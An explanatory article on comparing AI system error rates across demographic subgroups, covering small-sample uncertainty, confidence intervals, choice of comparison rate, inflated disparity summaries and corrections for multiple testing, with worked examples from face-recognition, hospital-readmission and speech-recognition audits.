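# Comparing error rates across many demographic subgroups: small samples, effect sizes and multiple testing

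## What a subgroup comparison measures

A disaggregated evaluation measures how well a system performs for each of several groups of people, whereas an ordinary evaluation gives one figure for everybody. The people in a group usually share a race, a sex, an age band or some combination of these. Researchers, developers, journalists and government laboratories run these evaluations on systems that make decisions about people, such as models that predict which patients will return to hospital or software that searches police photographs for a face. They run the system on cases for which they already know the right answer, then compare how often it makes mistakes in each group.

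In this field, a subgroup is any set of people who share one or more demographic attributes. An intersectional subgroup, such as women over 80 of one ethnicity, is defined by several attributes at once. The gap is the difference between a subgroup's error rate and a stated comparison rate. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes how people use such gaps to hold developers to account, to decide whether to keep using a system, and to find out what needs fixing. However, many subgroups are tiny, so their measured error rates depend partly on chance.

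### Why one overall rate is not enough

Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example. A test set holds 90 people from one group and 10 from another, and the system is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for the second group is zero.

Real cases are less tidy. British police use face-search software to compare a photograph of an unknown person with pictures from past arrests. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reported that, at the setting police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. The test itself, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), also covered the other kind of search, where the person is not in the database and the software ought to return nobody. At a similarity threshold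 of 0.8 the software wrongly returned somebody in 2.7% of these searches. For photographs of Black women the figure was 9.9%, and for photographs of Black men 0.4%. Splitting the results by race alone gives 5.5% for Black people, which is far from the truth for the women and for the men. (At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches vanished for every group, but the software then missed about 8% of the people who were in the database.)

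An audit that looks only at the overall failure rate can miss a failing subgroup, however many people it tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a system that fails 15% of the time for a subgroup making up 1% of the population and 2% of the time for everyone else, where the permitted rate is 5%. An overall audit of 400 people passes this system with probability 0.849. An audit of 1,600 passes it with probability 1.000, because the overall failure rate is about 2.1% and a larger sample estimates that rate more precisely. To have an 80% chance of certifying a subgroup that does meet the standard, auditors need to test 312 of its members, which requires a random sample of 31,200 people.

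### Three error rates, three denominators

A system that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes that should have been a no: the model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital, and the patient stays well. A false negative is a no that should have been a yes: the patient comes back, and the model gave no warning. Three rates follow, each with its own denominator:

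- overall error rate = all mistakes ÷ everyone in the subgroup
- false positive rate = false positives ÷ people whose right answer is no
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ people whose right answer is yes

Which error rate matters depends on whom the error harms. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a face-recognition lock controls an office door. A false positive lets in a stranger and harms the employer, while a false negative shuts out someone who works there.

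For example, a subgroup might have 500 patients, 12 of whom returned to hospital. The model missed 3 of those 12 and wrongly flagged 37 of the other 488. The overall error rate is 40 in 500, or 8%, and the false positive rate is 7.6%. The false negative rate is 25%, and its sample size is the 12 patients who returned, so reporting it with "n = 500" would be wrong. One more miss would raise the false negative rate to 33% but the overall error rate only to 8.2%.

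Even a large dataset can have few cases in some subgroups. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested several models on 19,938 hospital stays of US diabetes patients, 11.6% of which led to readmission within 30 days. They compared the true positive rate (the share of readmissions that a model flags, or one minus the false negative rate) by race. One group had 43 readmissions from 38 patients and another had 31 from 24, even though they had excluded every group with fewer than 30 stays either with or without a readmission.

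### From a count to a true rate

Evaluators usually want to know a subgroup's true error rate, which is the rate the system would show over all patients in that subgroup, including future ones. If a model misses three readmissions among 12 patients, those 12 are a sample from which to estimate the true rate. If the question is only how the model performed on those 12, there is nothing to estimate.

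The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. For a rate p measured on n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 10% and 100 people, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many people, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. The formula assumes that the n cases are independent. Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, warns that ten question templates, each repeated a hundred times, are not a thousand independent cases. The National Physical Laboratory's 7,427 searches were not all independent either, because they used photographs of only 401 people.

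The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. This formula can be badly wrong for small groups. If a system makes no mistakes on 12 people, the estimated error rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, even though 12 people are too few to show that the system never makes mistakes. For such cases, Wang recommends the Wilson interval, which gives reasonable ranges even when the estimated rate is near 0% or 100%. In this example, it runs from 0% to about 24%.

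The gap between two groups' rates has its own standard error. In Wang's worked example, a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group (30%) and 80 of 200 in another (40%). The gap is 10 points and its standard error is about 8, so the 95% interval for the smaller group's rate relative to the larger group's runs from 26 points below to 6 points above, which is compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

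The p-value is the probability that sampling alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. For Wang's two groups, it is about 0.2. It is not the probability that the gap is zero. By convention, evaluators call a gap "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. With very few cases, the p-value can depend heavily on one person's result. Zhang and Chu rescored their hospital records with the same language model after changing only how the graphics processor rounded its numbers. The model flagged 10 rather than 11 of the 43 readmissions among Hispanic patients, and 199 rather than 200 of the 1,731 among white patients. The p-value for that gap rose from 0.005 to 0.018.

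A test can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the evaluator declares a gap real but the true gap is zero. When the true gap is zero, a single test at the 0.05 level produces a false alarm about 5% of the time. (The term "false positive" is reserved here for the classifier's own mistakes.) A missed gap is a real one that the evaluator fails to declare. Power is the probability that the test detects a real gap of a given size. If the true gap between Wang's groups were exactly 10 points, a test on groups of 40 and 200 people would have a power of about 24%. Reaching the customary target of 80% would take groups of about 200 and 1,000.

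Low power makes reassuring results hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, lists three explanations for a clean result: the system treats the groups alike, the auditors examined features unrelated to the problem, or the subgroup had too few people for them to detect a gap. The results alone don't show which explanation applies. Some groups are so small that no result could count as significant, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this limit for groups of different sizes. For instance, if half the population gets a negative decision, a group of four can never reach the 0.05 level, because even four negatives out of four would occur by chance one time in sixteen (0.0625).

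### Compared with what?

To measure a gap, evaluators compare a subgroup's error rate with a second number, and they disagree about which one to use. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons between every pair of groups, between each group and the best-performing group, and between each group and everyone outside it. The audit toolkit *Aequitas* (2018) compares each group with a reference group, which may be the largest group, the one with the lowest rate, or one that society has historically favoured. Other evaluators use the overall rate.

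The choice changes the answer a good deal. Here is the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women in the police test, set against five different comparison rates from the same results:

| Comparison | Its rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 7.2 points | 3.7 |
| All women | 3.8% | 6.1 points | 2.6 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 9.5 points | about 25 |
| White people | 0.04% | 9.9 points | about 250 |
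| White men | 0.0% | 9.9 points | undefined |

The differences are all between 6 and 10 points, but the ratios range from under 3 to undefined (division by zero). Neither scale is more correct than the other. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a false negative rate of 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people. The difference of 9 points may sound modest, but the risk is ten times as high for non-binary people.

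The overall rate has a quirk as a yardstick, which is that the subgroup is part of it. *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024) keeps comparison with the whole population apart from comparison with the complement, meaning everyone else. If the subgroup makes up a share w of the people tested, then

gap from the overall rate = (1 − w) × gap from everyone else.

A subgroup's error rate can be compared with the overall rate or with the rate for everyone outside the subgroup. The two gaps are practically equal for a subgroup that is 1% of the population, but for one that is half the population, the gap from the overall rate is half the gap from everyone else. For example, if two equal halves have error rates of 14% and 6%, the overall rate is 10%, so the worse half is 8 points above the other half but only 4 points above the overall rate. Comparing against the best-performing group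 has a different drawback, since a small group may be best only by luck.

When there are many groups, evaluators often reduce the groups' rates to one figure. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found several such figures in use, including the highest rate minus the lowest, the highest divided by the lowest, and the largest distance from the average. Wang advises always naming the reference group and not treating a dominant group as the default.

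Wang and Petersen and colleagues disagree about what to report. Wang wants a confidence interval for the gap itself, because readers who see two separate intervals tend to check whether they overlap, and that check is too strict. If both groups have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.9 times that standard error, whereas a test at the 0.05 level needs 2.8 times. Petersen and colleagues would rather report each group's interval and leave out differences and ratios, so that an expert in the field can judge which differences matter. An evaluator can report both, but a reader who cares about the gap needs Wang's interval.

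### How fast groups shrink

Combining two sexes, five age bands and six ethnicities gives 60 intersectional subgroups, and people are not spread evenly among them. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew an evaluation set of 5,000 patients from the same diabetes records that Zhang and Chu used. The set included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Sex, age and race or ethnicity together gave 32 subgroups, 8 of which had fewer than 10 people and nearly half of which had fewer than 25.

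Those counts include all patients, but the false negative rate is calculated only from those who were readmitted. At the 11.6% readmission rate in Zhang and Chu's data, six patients would have 0.7 readmissions on average. There is a nearly even chance that they would have none, which would leave the false negative rate undefined because its denominator is zero.

Lum and colleagues note that in the Adult income dataset, a common benchmark, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have exactly one. Evaluators commonly drop small groups or combine them as "other". Herlihy and colleagues object that this hides the people an intersectional analysis is for, and they instead propose a regression that borrows information from related subgroups.

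Setting a minimum subgroup size doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Petersen and colleagues tested a model of reoffending on about 930 young people in Catalonia and looked only at the 41 subgroups with at least 100 people. The uncertainty was still so large that they judged it nearly impossible to make reliable statements about fairness. When they tested a model of depression risk on about 160,000 people, with at least 2,000 in each subgroup, they could say that the model worked better for some groups than others.

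### An invented audit of twenty groups

The rival ways of handling such numbers are easiest to compare on one set of results. Suppose that auditors measure a system's overall error rate in twenty groups, so that every member of a group counts in its denominator. They compare each group with a rate of 10%, which comes from past records so extensive that they can treat it as known, with no standard error of its own. They do not know the true rate of any of the twenty groups. Fifteen groups come out close to 10%. The other five do not:

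| Group | People | Errors | Error rate | Gap from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% | +1 point |
| B | 25 | 5 | 20% | +10 points |
| C | 400 | 60 | 15% | +5 points |
| D | 100 | 17 | 17% | +7 points |
| E | 25 | 0 | 0% | −10 points |

The four groups above 10% rank B, D, C, A by error rate and in the reverse order by the number of people the system got wrong.

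## Why the smallest groups show the most extreme error rates

In the invented audit, the highest error rate (20%) and the lowest (0%) both belong to groups of 25 people. Chance could produce this pattern even if the system treated every group alike, because a rate from 25 people varies far more from sample to sample than a rate from 10,000. People who disagree about how to compare subgroups all accept this.

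The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), follows from a short calculation. Score each person 1 if the system makes a mistake about them and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the true error rate.

- One person's score has an average of p. Its variance, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
- The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of mistakes among n people has a variance of np(1 − p).
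- The error rate is that number divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of this.

If the true error rate is 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 6 percentage points for a group of 25 people and 0.6 points for a group of 2,500, so a group one hundredth the size has a standard error ten times as large.

### Small counties and small schools

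*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people lost money or drew false conclusions because they did not know this square-root rule, which the mathematician Abraham de Moivre described in 1730. The oldest case concerns the English mint. From 1150, officials checked new coins by weighing perhaps 100 together and allowed the batch 100 times the tolerance for one coin. Random variation in the total weight grows only with the square root of the number of coins, so the allowance was about ten times too large. Someone at the mint could pick out the heavy coins, recast them at the proper weight and keep the spare gold.

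Wainer's second case is closer to a fairness audit. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are mostly rural and lie in the same regions, the Midwest, South and West, often next door to each other. Clean air and fresh food are therefore a poor explanation for the low rates. Both groups of counties have small populations. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest. Rates in small counties ranged from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while those in the largest counties were all near 5.

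The third case is a study by Wainer and a colleague of fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest (the smallest 3%), about four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Supporters of small schools had relied on this kind of evidence, and the Gates Foundation, which had given about $1.7 billion to education projects by 2001, backed small schools across the country. However, nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the 50 smallest. In 2005, the statistician Gelman published a similar example on his blog, sent in by the economist Alex Tabarrok. North Carolina paid awards to the schools whose test scores rose most. Schools in the smallest tenth won the top honours 27% of the time and schools in the largest tenth about 1%, but the worst results also came from the smallest tenth.

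Chance tends to push small units towards both ends of a list, as it did here, but size can also be related to the average. Average scores were about the same at every school size in fifth grade, but larger schools did better on average in eleventh grade. Wainer thinks this may be because they can offer more courses and specialist teachers. Small schools were still overrepresented at both extremes in that grade. An auditor can likewise expect error rates to vary more among small groups, but has to check separately whether those rates are higher on average.

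### An audit with no true differences

Suppose that a system has a true error rate of exactly 10% in each of twenty groups, and that auditors test 25 people from each. On average, about two of the groups will show an error rate of 20% or more, and one or two will show no errors at all. The worst group will average about 22% and the best about 1%, a distance of 21 points between groups that do not differ. Larger groups shrink the distance:

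| People per group | Standard error | Expected distance, highest to lowest | Groups expected at 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 points | 21 points | 2 |
| 100 | 3 points | 11 points | 0.04 |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 6 points | practically 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.6 points | 2 points | practically 0 |

Real audits mix large and small groups, and the small groups tend to have both the highest and lowest error rates. If ten of the groups had 25 people each and the other ten had 2,500 each, the highest and lowest rates would both come from small groups more than 99% of the time.

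Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, ran simulations of this kind for models that predict how students will do. In one, 10 of the 1,000 students formed a small group, and the right answer was yes for 30% of the students in each group. The researchers gave the model a 10% chance of being wrong about each student in either group and ran the simulation 100 times. The gap in false positive rates between the small group and everyone else should have been about zero, but in the middle 90% of runs it ranged from 11.5 points below zero to 18.8 points above. The range was this wide because the right answer was no for only seven of the ten students, so each false positive moved the group's rate by 14 points, and two were enough to reach the top of the range.

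Chance can also push a small group's results further in one direction than the other. Choi and colleagues repeated the exercise with the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random person whose right answer is yes higher than a random person whose right answer is no. They set the true AUC at 0.9 for everyone and gave the small group one yes among its ten students. The gap now ranged from −0.339 to 0.121. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the small group had much more room to look worse than the rest than to look better. Someone who saw many such audits might wrongly conclude that models fail small groups, when the pattern comes from the measure.

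Error rates in small groups also move in large steps. In a group of 25, the error rate can only be a multiple of 4%, so it can never equal the true 10%. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, studied these steps for 21 measures and counted how often each measure is undefined. For ten people, there are 286 possible combinations of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. In 11 of them no one is actually positive, so calculating the true positive rate would require dividing by zero.

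### Looking extreme and testing as significant

Small groups top the rankings by chance, but a valid test does not raise more false alarms about them than about large groups, because it measures each gap in standard errors. A group with 5 mistakes in 25 is 10 points above a comparison rate of 10%. That is 1.67 standard errors, and the 0.05 level requires 1.96. The group would need 6 mistakes, or 24%, to be significantly worse, whereas a group of 2,500 would need only 11.2%. If the true rate is 10%, a group of 25 has 6 or more mistakes 3.3% of the time, which is below 5% because mistakes come in whole numbers.

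Briscoe and colleagues propose a test based on this principle. It compares a group's score with the scores that samples of the same size from a reference group would produce. In their example, the reference accuracy is 75% and a group of 100 people scores 80%. If the group were no different from the reference group, about 90% of samples of that size would score lower, so the result is fairly high but not remarkable.

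The usual 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, isn't valid for small groups. It takes its standard error from the observed rate, so it has zero width when a group shows no errors. In the audit with no true differences, 7.2% of groups of 25 show no errors, and the interval wrongly excludes the true rate of 10% for all of them. It also excludes 10% for groups with 7 or more errors, which are another 0.9% of groups. The false alarm rate is then about 8% per group instead of 5%, and the chance of at least one false alarm among the twenty groups is about 82%. Nearly nine in ten of these false alarms would suggest that the system works unusually well for some group. If the auditors then used that group as the standard for the others, every other group would look worse than it is.

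The problem grows as groups shrink and systems improve. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a system that is right 95% of the time. With 20 cases, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 66% of the time, and with 10 cases only 40%. The figure for 10 cases is so low because the system gets all ten right 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the interval then contains only the value 100%, which misses the true rate.

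More cases help, but slowly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations of language models, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They point out that several recent works on evaluating language models recommend or use this interval, including the report on Meta's Llama 3.

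The Wilson interval repairs this. Rather than calculate one standard error from the observed rate, it goes through every possible true rate p, calculates the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 0 mistakes in 25, it keeps every p for which

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/25).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≤ 1.96²/(25 + 1.96²) = 13%, so the interval runs from 0% to 13% and includes 10%. Its midpoint is the error rate the group would have if about four imaginary people were added, half of them counted as errors. The addition matters less as the group grows. In Anglin's simulations, the coverage of the 95% Wilson interval never fell below 89% and was usually within 2.5 points of 95%.

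Here are both intervals for the five unusual groups in the invented audit:

| Group | Mistakes | Error rate | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 of 10,000 | 11% | 10.4% to 11.6% | 10.4% to 11.6% |
| B | 5 of 25 | 20% | 4.3% to 35.7% | 8.9% to 39.1% |
| C | 60 of 400 | 15% | 11.5% to 18.5% | 11.8% to 18.8% |
| D | 17 of 100 | 17% | 9.6% to 24.4% | 10.9% to 25.5% |
| E | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13.3% |

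With the Wald interval, E's error rate is significantly below 10% and D's is not significantly above it. With the Wilson interval, D's difference from 10% is significant and E's is not. When each group is tested separately with this interval, A, C and D differ from 10%, while B, which has the highest error rate, might not.

The bootstrap is a popular alternative. The evaluator draws many new samples of the same size from the people already tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate each time. The interval is the middle 95% of those rates. Choi and colleagues recommend this method to researchers who cannot collect more data about a small group. But resampling 25 people who all had correct results can only give more correct results, so the interval again has zero width. In Anglin's simulation with 20 cases, the basic bootstrap did no better than the Wald interval, and *Statistical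 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns against using it for extremely small samples. Anglin found that adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling mostly fixes the problem. The adjusted bootstrap is useful for measures that have no Wilson interval, but the Wilson interval is simpler for a plain error rate.

Choi and colleagues use Newcombe's method, which combines two groups' Wilson intervals, to calculate an interval for the gap between the groups' measured rates. They applied it to a model that predicted which of 3,630 students would graduate. The false positive rate, meaning the share of dropouts the model predicted would graduate, was 6.3 points higher for women than for men, with an interval from 2.8 points lower to 15.3 points higher. The interval is wide because the test set held only about 210 dropouts of each sex.

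### Testing the worst group after finding it

Even a valid interval can mislead if the evaluator first looks for the worst group and then tests only that one. The 5% false alarm rate applies to a group the evaluator picked before seeing the results. In the audit with no true differences, a particular group of 25 has at least 6 mistakes 3.3% of the time, but the worst of the twenty groups does so 49% of the time. An ordinary p-value for the worst group doesn't account for the twenty comparisons the evaluator made by eye to find it.

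Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, treat this as a general problem of choosing the best or worst of many candidates, including demographic groups. The chosen candidate usually owes its rank partly to luck, so its measured value tends to be more extreme than its true one, especially when many candidates are nearly tied. Their correction widens the confidence interval when there are many close competitors, and the corrected interval approaches the ordinary one when one candidate is far ahead of the rest. The same problem arises in clinical trials. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) notes that when researchers search a trial for the patients whom a treatment harms most, the estimate for those patients is biased towards the extreme and the ordinary interval contains the true effect too rarely.

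Group B's error rate of 20% could easily be this high by chance. Among twenty groups of 25 people with the same true error rate, the highest observed rate would average 22%. Testing a fresh sample of people from group B would avoid the problem, because the new results played no part in singling out the group.

### Many recordings, few people

A group's effective sample size can also be smaller than its number of recordings or responses. Speech recognition audits often use dozens of recordings from each speaker, and audits of language models often repeat each prompt many times. If a system transcribes one speaker's accent poorly, it will probably make mistakes in most of that speaker's recordings, so a second recording from that speaker adds less information than one from a new speaker.

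The design effect is the factor by which repeated measurements of the same people raise the variance. It is approximately 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of recordings per person and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. If 25 people each supply 40 recordings and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 4.9, so the 1,000 recordings carry about as much information as 204 independent ones. At a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is then 2.1 percentage points, compared with the 0.9 that the simple formula would give for 1,000 cases. If ρ were 1, the extra recordings would add no information, just as rerunning a prompt adds none when the model always gives the same answer.

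Anglin simulated between 5 and 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with ρ at about 0.11. Intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Using the effective number of texts instead of the actual number, and allowing for the small number of people, brought this back to about 95%. Because texts by the same person are correlated, adding people narrows the interval more than collecting more texts from each person. With 400 texts, a true rate of 90% and ρ = 0.1, the interval is ±4.3 points if 40 people wrote 10 texts each, but ±9.3 points if 8 people wrote 50 each.

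Differences between speakers can cause many false alarms in fairness comparisons. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) simulated two groups with the same true word error rate, the number of wrongly recognised words divided by the number spoken. Each group had 5,000 recordings from 100 speakers. When the speakers differed a good deal, the usual comparison of the two groups' rates produced a false alarm 42.6% of the time. A regression with a separate random effect for each speaker had a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

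They then compared men and women on LibriSpeech, a standard speech dataset with two test sets. On the first, with 40 speakers, the men's word error rate was 0.86 times the women's (usual 95% interval 0.76 to 0.97), which is significantly lower. On the second, with 33 speakers, it was 1.34 times the women's (1.23 to 1.46), which is significantly higher. When they included speaker effects, the intervals widened to 0.67 to 1.14 and 0.93 to 1.76, and neither difference was significant. The thousands of recordings in each test set came from only about 20 people of each sex. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) later used the same regression to compare demographic groups in a new dataset.

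The same correction matters for language models. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, ran repeated trials that shared a prompt and a game history. It first calculated Wilson intervals as if the trials were independent, then resampled whole sets of related trials together. The resampled intervals were typically about four times as wide. The Wilson interval corrects for small counts, but it doesn't account for dependence between cases.

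### Summary figures that overstate disparity

Lum and colleagues showed that single-figure summaries of disparity across many groups, such as the highest rate minus the lowest, are biased upwards, meaning that on average they overstate the disparity. Chance tends to have raised the highest measured rate and lowered the lowest, and both errors widen the gap between them. With twenty identical groups of 25, the measured gap averages 21 points, although the true gap is zero.

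Averaging over all the groups does not remove the bias. One summary takes each group's distance from the average rate, ignores the sign and averages the results. Random errors above and below the average would cancel if the signs remained, but without the signs they all count as disparity. The variance across groups has the same bias, and here Lum and colleagues could write down its exact size:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

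In the audit with no true differences, the true variance is zero and the squared standard error is 0.06², or 0.0036. The measured variance therefore averages 0.0036, as if the groups' true rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

They also ran simulations in which they divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six summary measures of disparity they tried were too high, and the bias grew as the groups became more numerous and smaller. This makes it risky to compare disparities across attributes. If auditors divide the same people into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups, the system will look more unequal by language even when the true disparities are the same size. The bias could also lead developers to adjust a system that already treats everyone alike, and perhaps make it less accurate for everyone.

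The formula suggests its own remedy, which is to estimate the average squared standard error and subtract it from the measured variance. If the result is negative, evaluators report zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and in the simulations it removed the bias. But evaluators also need an interval, and the ordinary bootstrap fails badly here. Lum and colleagues tested it on 100 groups, either with 50 people each or with between 10 and 90. The system's true accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

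| True accuracy | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Without a correction, the interval for the variance between groups will almost always exclude zero, even if the groups have the same true error rate. The interval is made of variances calculated from resamples, and a variance is never negative. It is zero only if every group has exactly the same measured rate, which almost never happens in a resample.

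The single correction fails because the bootstrap adds noise of its own. The original sample varies around the true rate, and each resample then varies around the original sample. For a group of n people with true rate p, the variance of a resampled rate is

p(1 − p)/n × (2 − 1/n),

which is almost twice the ordinary value. Subtracting the ordinary value leaves about half of the noise behind. The double correction subtracts the full amount from each resample, and its intervals had close to the intended coverage, or more than that when the groups were equal.

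Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult dataset, census records for 48,842 people. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on 30% of the records, where it was right 87.3% of the time. They compared five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set and the smallest age group 0.1%, or about 15 people. The true positive rate has an even smaller denominator because it is calculated only from people who did earn more than $50,000. For this rate, the uncorrected intervals suggested clear disparities by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero, so the disparities were no longer significant.

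The re-analysis shows that the first conclusion was unreliable, but not that the model works equally well for everyone. Some groups are so small that a real disparity could easily go undetected, and Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee fairness. Their correction also makes no adjustment for groups of one person, of which the Adult data contain many. It estimates each group's standard error from its observed rate, as the Wald interval does, and a group of one always has a rate of 0% or 100%, which gives an estimated standard error of zero.

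Calibration error has the same upward bias. If a risk model is well calibrated, then, for example, 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. The usual measure sorts people into bins by predicted risk, often 15 of them, and averages the absolute difference between the predicted and observed rates. A group of 150 people would have about 10 in each bin. If the true risk in a bin is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by 16 points even when every predicted risk is correct. Petersen and colleagues used synthetic data to show that the standard measures give higher errors for smaller samples from the same well-calibrated model. An auditor comparing a minority with a majority could therefore find a calibration gap that comes entirely from the difference in group size.

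Their alternative subtracts an estimate of the noise and adjusts the number of bins to the data, with at least 10 people in each bin. It was less biased than the other measures they tested. When they used it on their depression model, the groups with poorer calibration still tended to be small. Some of that pattern may be real, because a model often has fewer examples to learn from in a small group.

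## The case for correcting for the number of groups tested

An audit that tests a hundred groups at the 0.05 level will raise about five false alarms on average if the system treats every group alike. People who favour correction therefore argue that auditors should require stronger evidence for each gap as the number of tests rises. Otherwise auditors will report gaps that do not exist, and developers will spend money on them, or retrain a fair system and perhaps make it less accurate. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly declaring a violation can carry regulatory and organisational costs, so auditors should declare one only on strong evidence. A developer who looks for a reported gap in new data and cannot find it also has reason to doubt the auditors' next report, even if its findings are correct.

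### How false alarms add up

Suppose that the true gap is zero in each of m groups. A test at the 0.05 level avoids a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the tests are independent, all m of them avoid one with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, so

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m.

| Tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected number of false alarms |
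|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

Statisticians call a set of tests whose false alarms they count together a family. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in the family. The table assumes that each test has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, which gives a 64% chance for twenty groups. With the Wald interval and 25 people in each group, the chance was 82%.

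False alarms can also make up a large share of what an audit reports. Suppose 10 of 100 groups have real gaps and each test has 50% power. On average, the audit will find 5 of the real gaps and raise 4.5 false alarms among the other 90 groups, so nearly half of its findings will be wrong.

### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning comes from ISIS-2, a medical trial published in 1988 that gave about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks either a month of aspirin or a placebo. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin died within a month, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo. Aspirin plainly worked, but the researchers then divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results are. Aspirin appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns but to be useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, among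 whom 150 died with aspirin and 147 without. Among all the other signs together, 654 died with aspirin and 869 without.

The aspirin example is useful because nobody believes that the drug's effect depends on a patient's star sign. The researchers looked at all twelve signs and combined the least promising ones, and the apparent difference was due to chance. Peto complains that doctors often believe exploratory subgroup results that are statistically no better than this one, and change how they treat patients because of them.

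*A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes one such result, from a 1978 trial which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998. Only 179 of the trial's 585 patients were women, which made a real benefit hard to detect, so a correction for multiple tests alone would not have prevented this mistake. But the case shows that regulators can act for twenty years on an apparent difference between two demographic groups.

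### Three corrections on one list

Suppose an audit compares ten groups with a reference rate and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest: 0.0008, 0.0053, 0.012, 0.019, 0.028, 0.041, 0.09, 0.22, 0.51 and 0.83. Without a correction, the auditors would call the six gaps with p-values below 0.05 statistically significant. Three common corrections replace that threshold with stricter ones.

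**Bonferroni.** Divide 0.05 by the number of tests and compare every p-value with the result. Here the threshold is 0.005, and only 0.0008 passes.

Under **Holm's method**, the auditors compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If it passes, they compare the next with 0.05/9, then the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.0008 passes, 0.0053 passes because 0.05/9 is 0.0056, and 0.012 fails because 0.05/8 is 0.0063, so the auditors declare two gaps.

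Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditors compare the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05 × 1/10, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/10, and so on up to 0.05 × 10/10. They find the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold, then declare that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value significant. Here that is the fourth p-value, 0.019, which is below its threshold of 0.020, so they declare four gaps significant.

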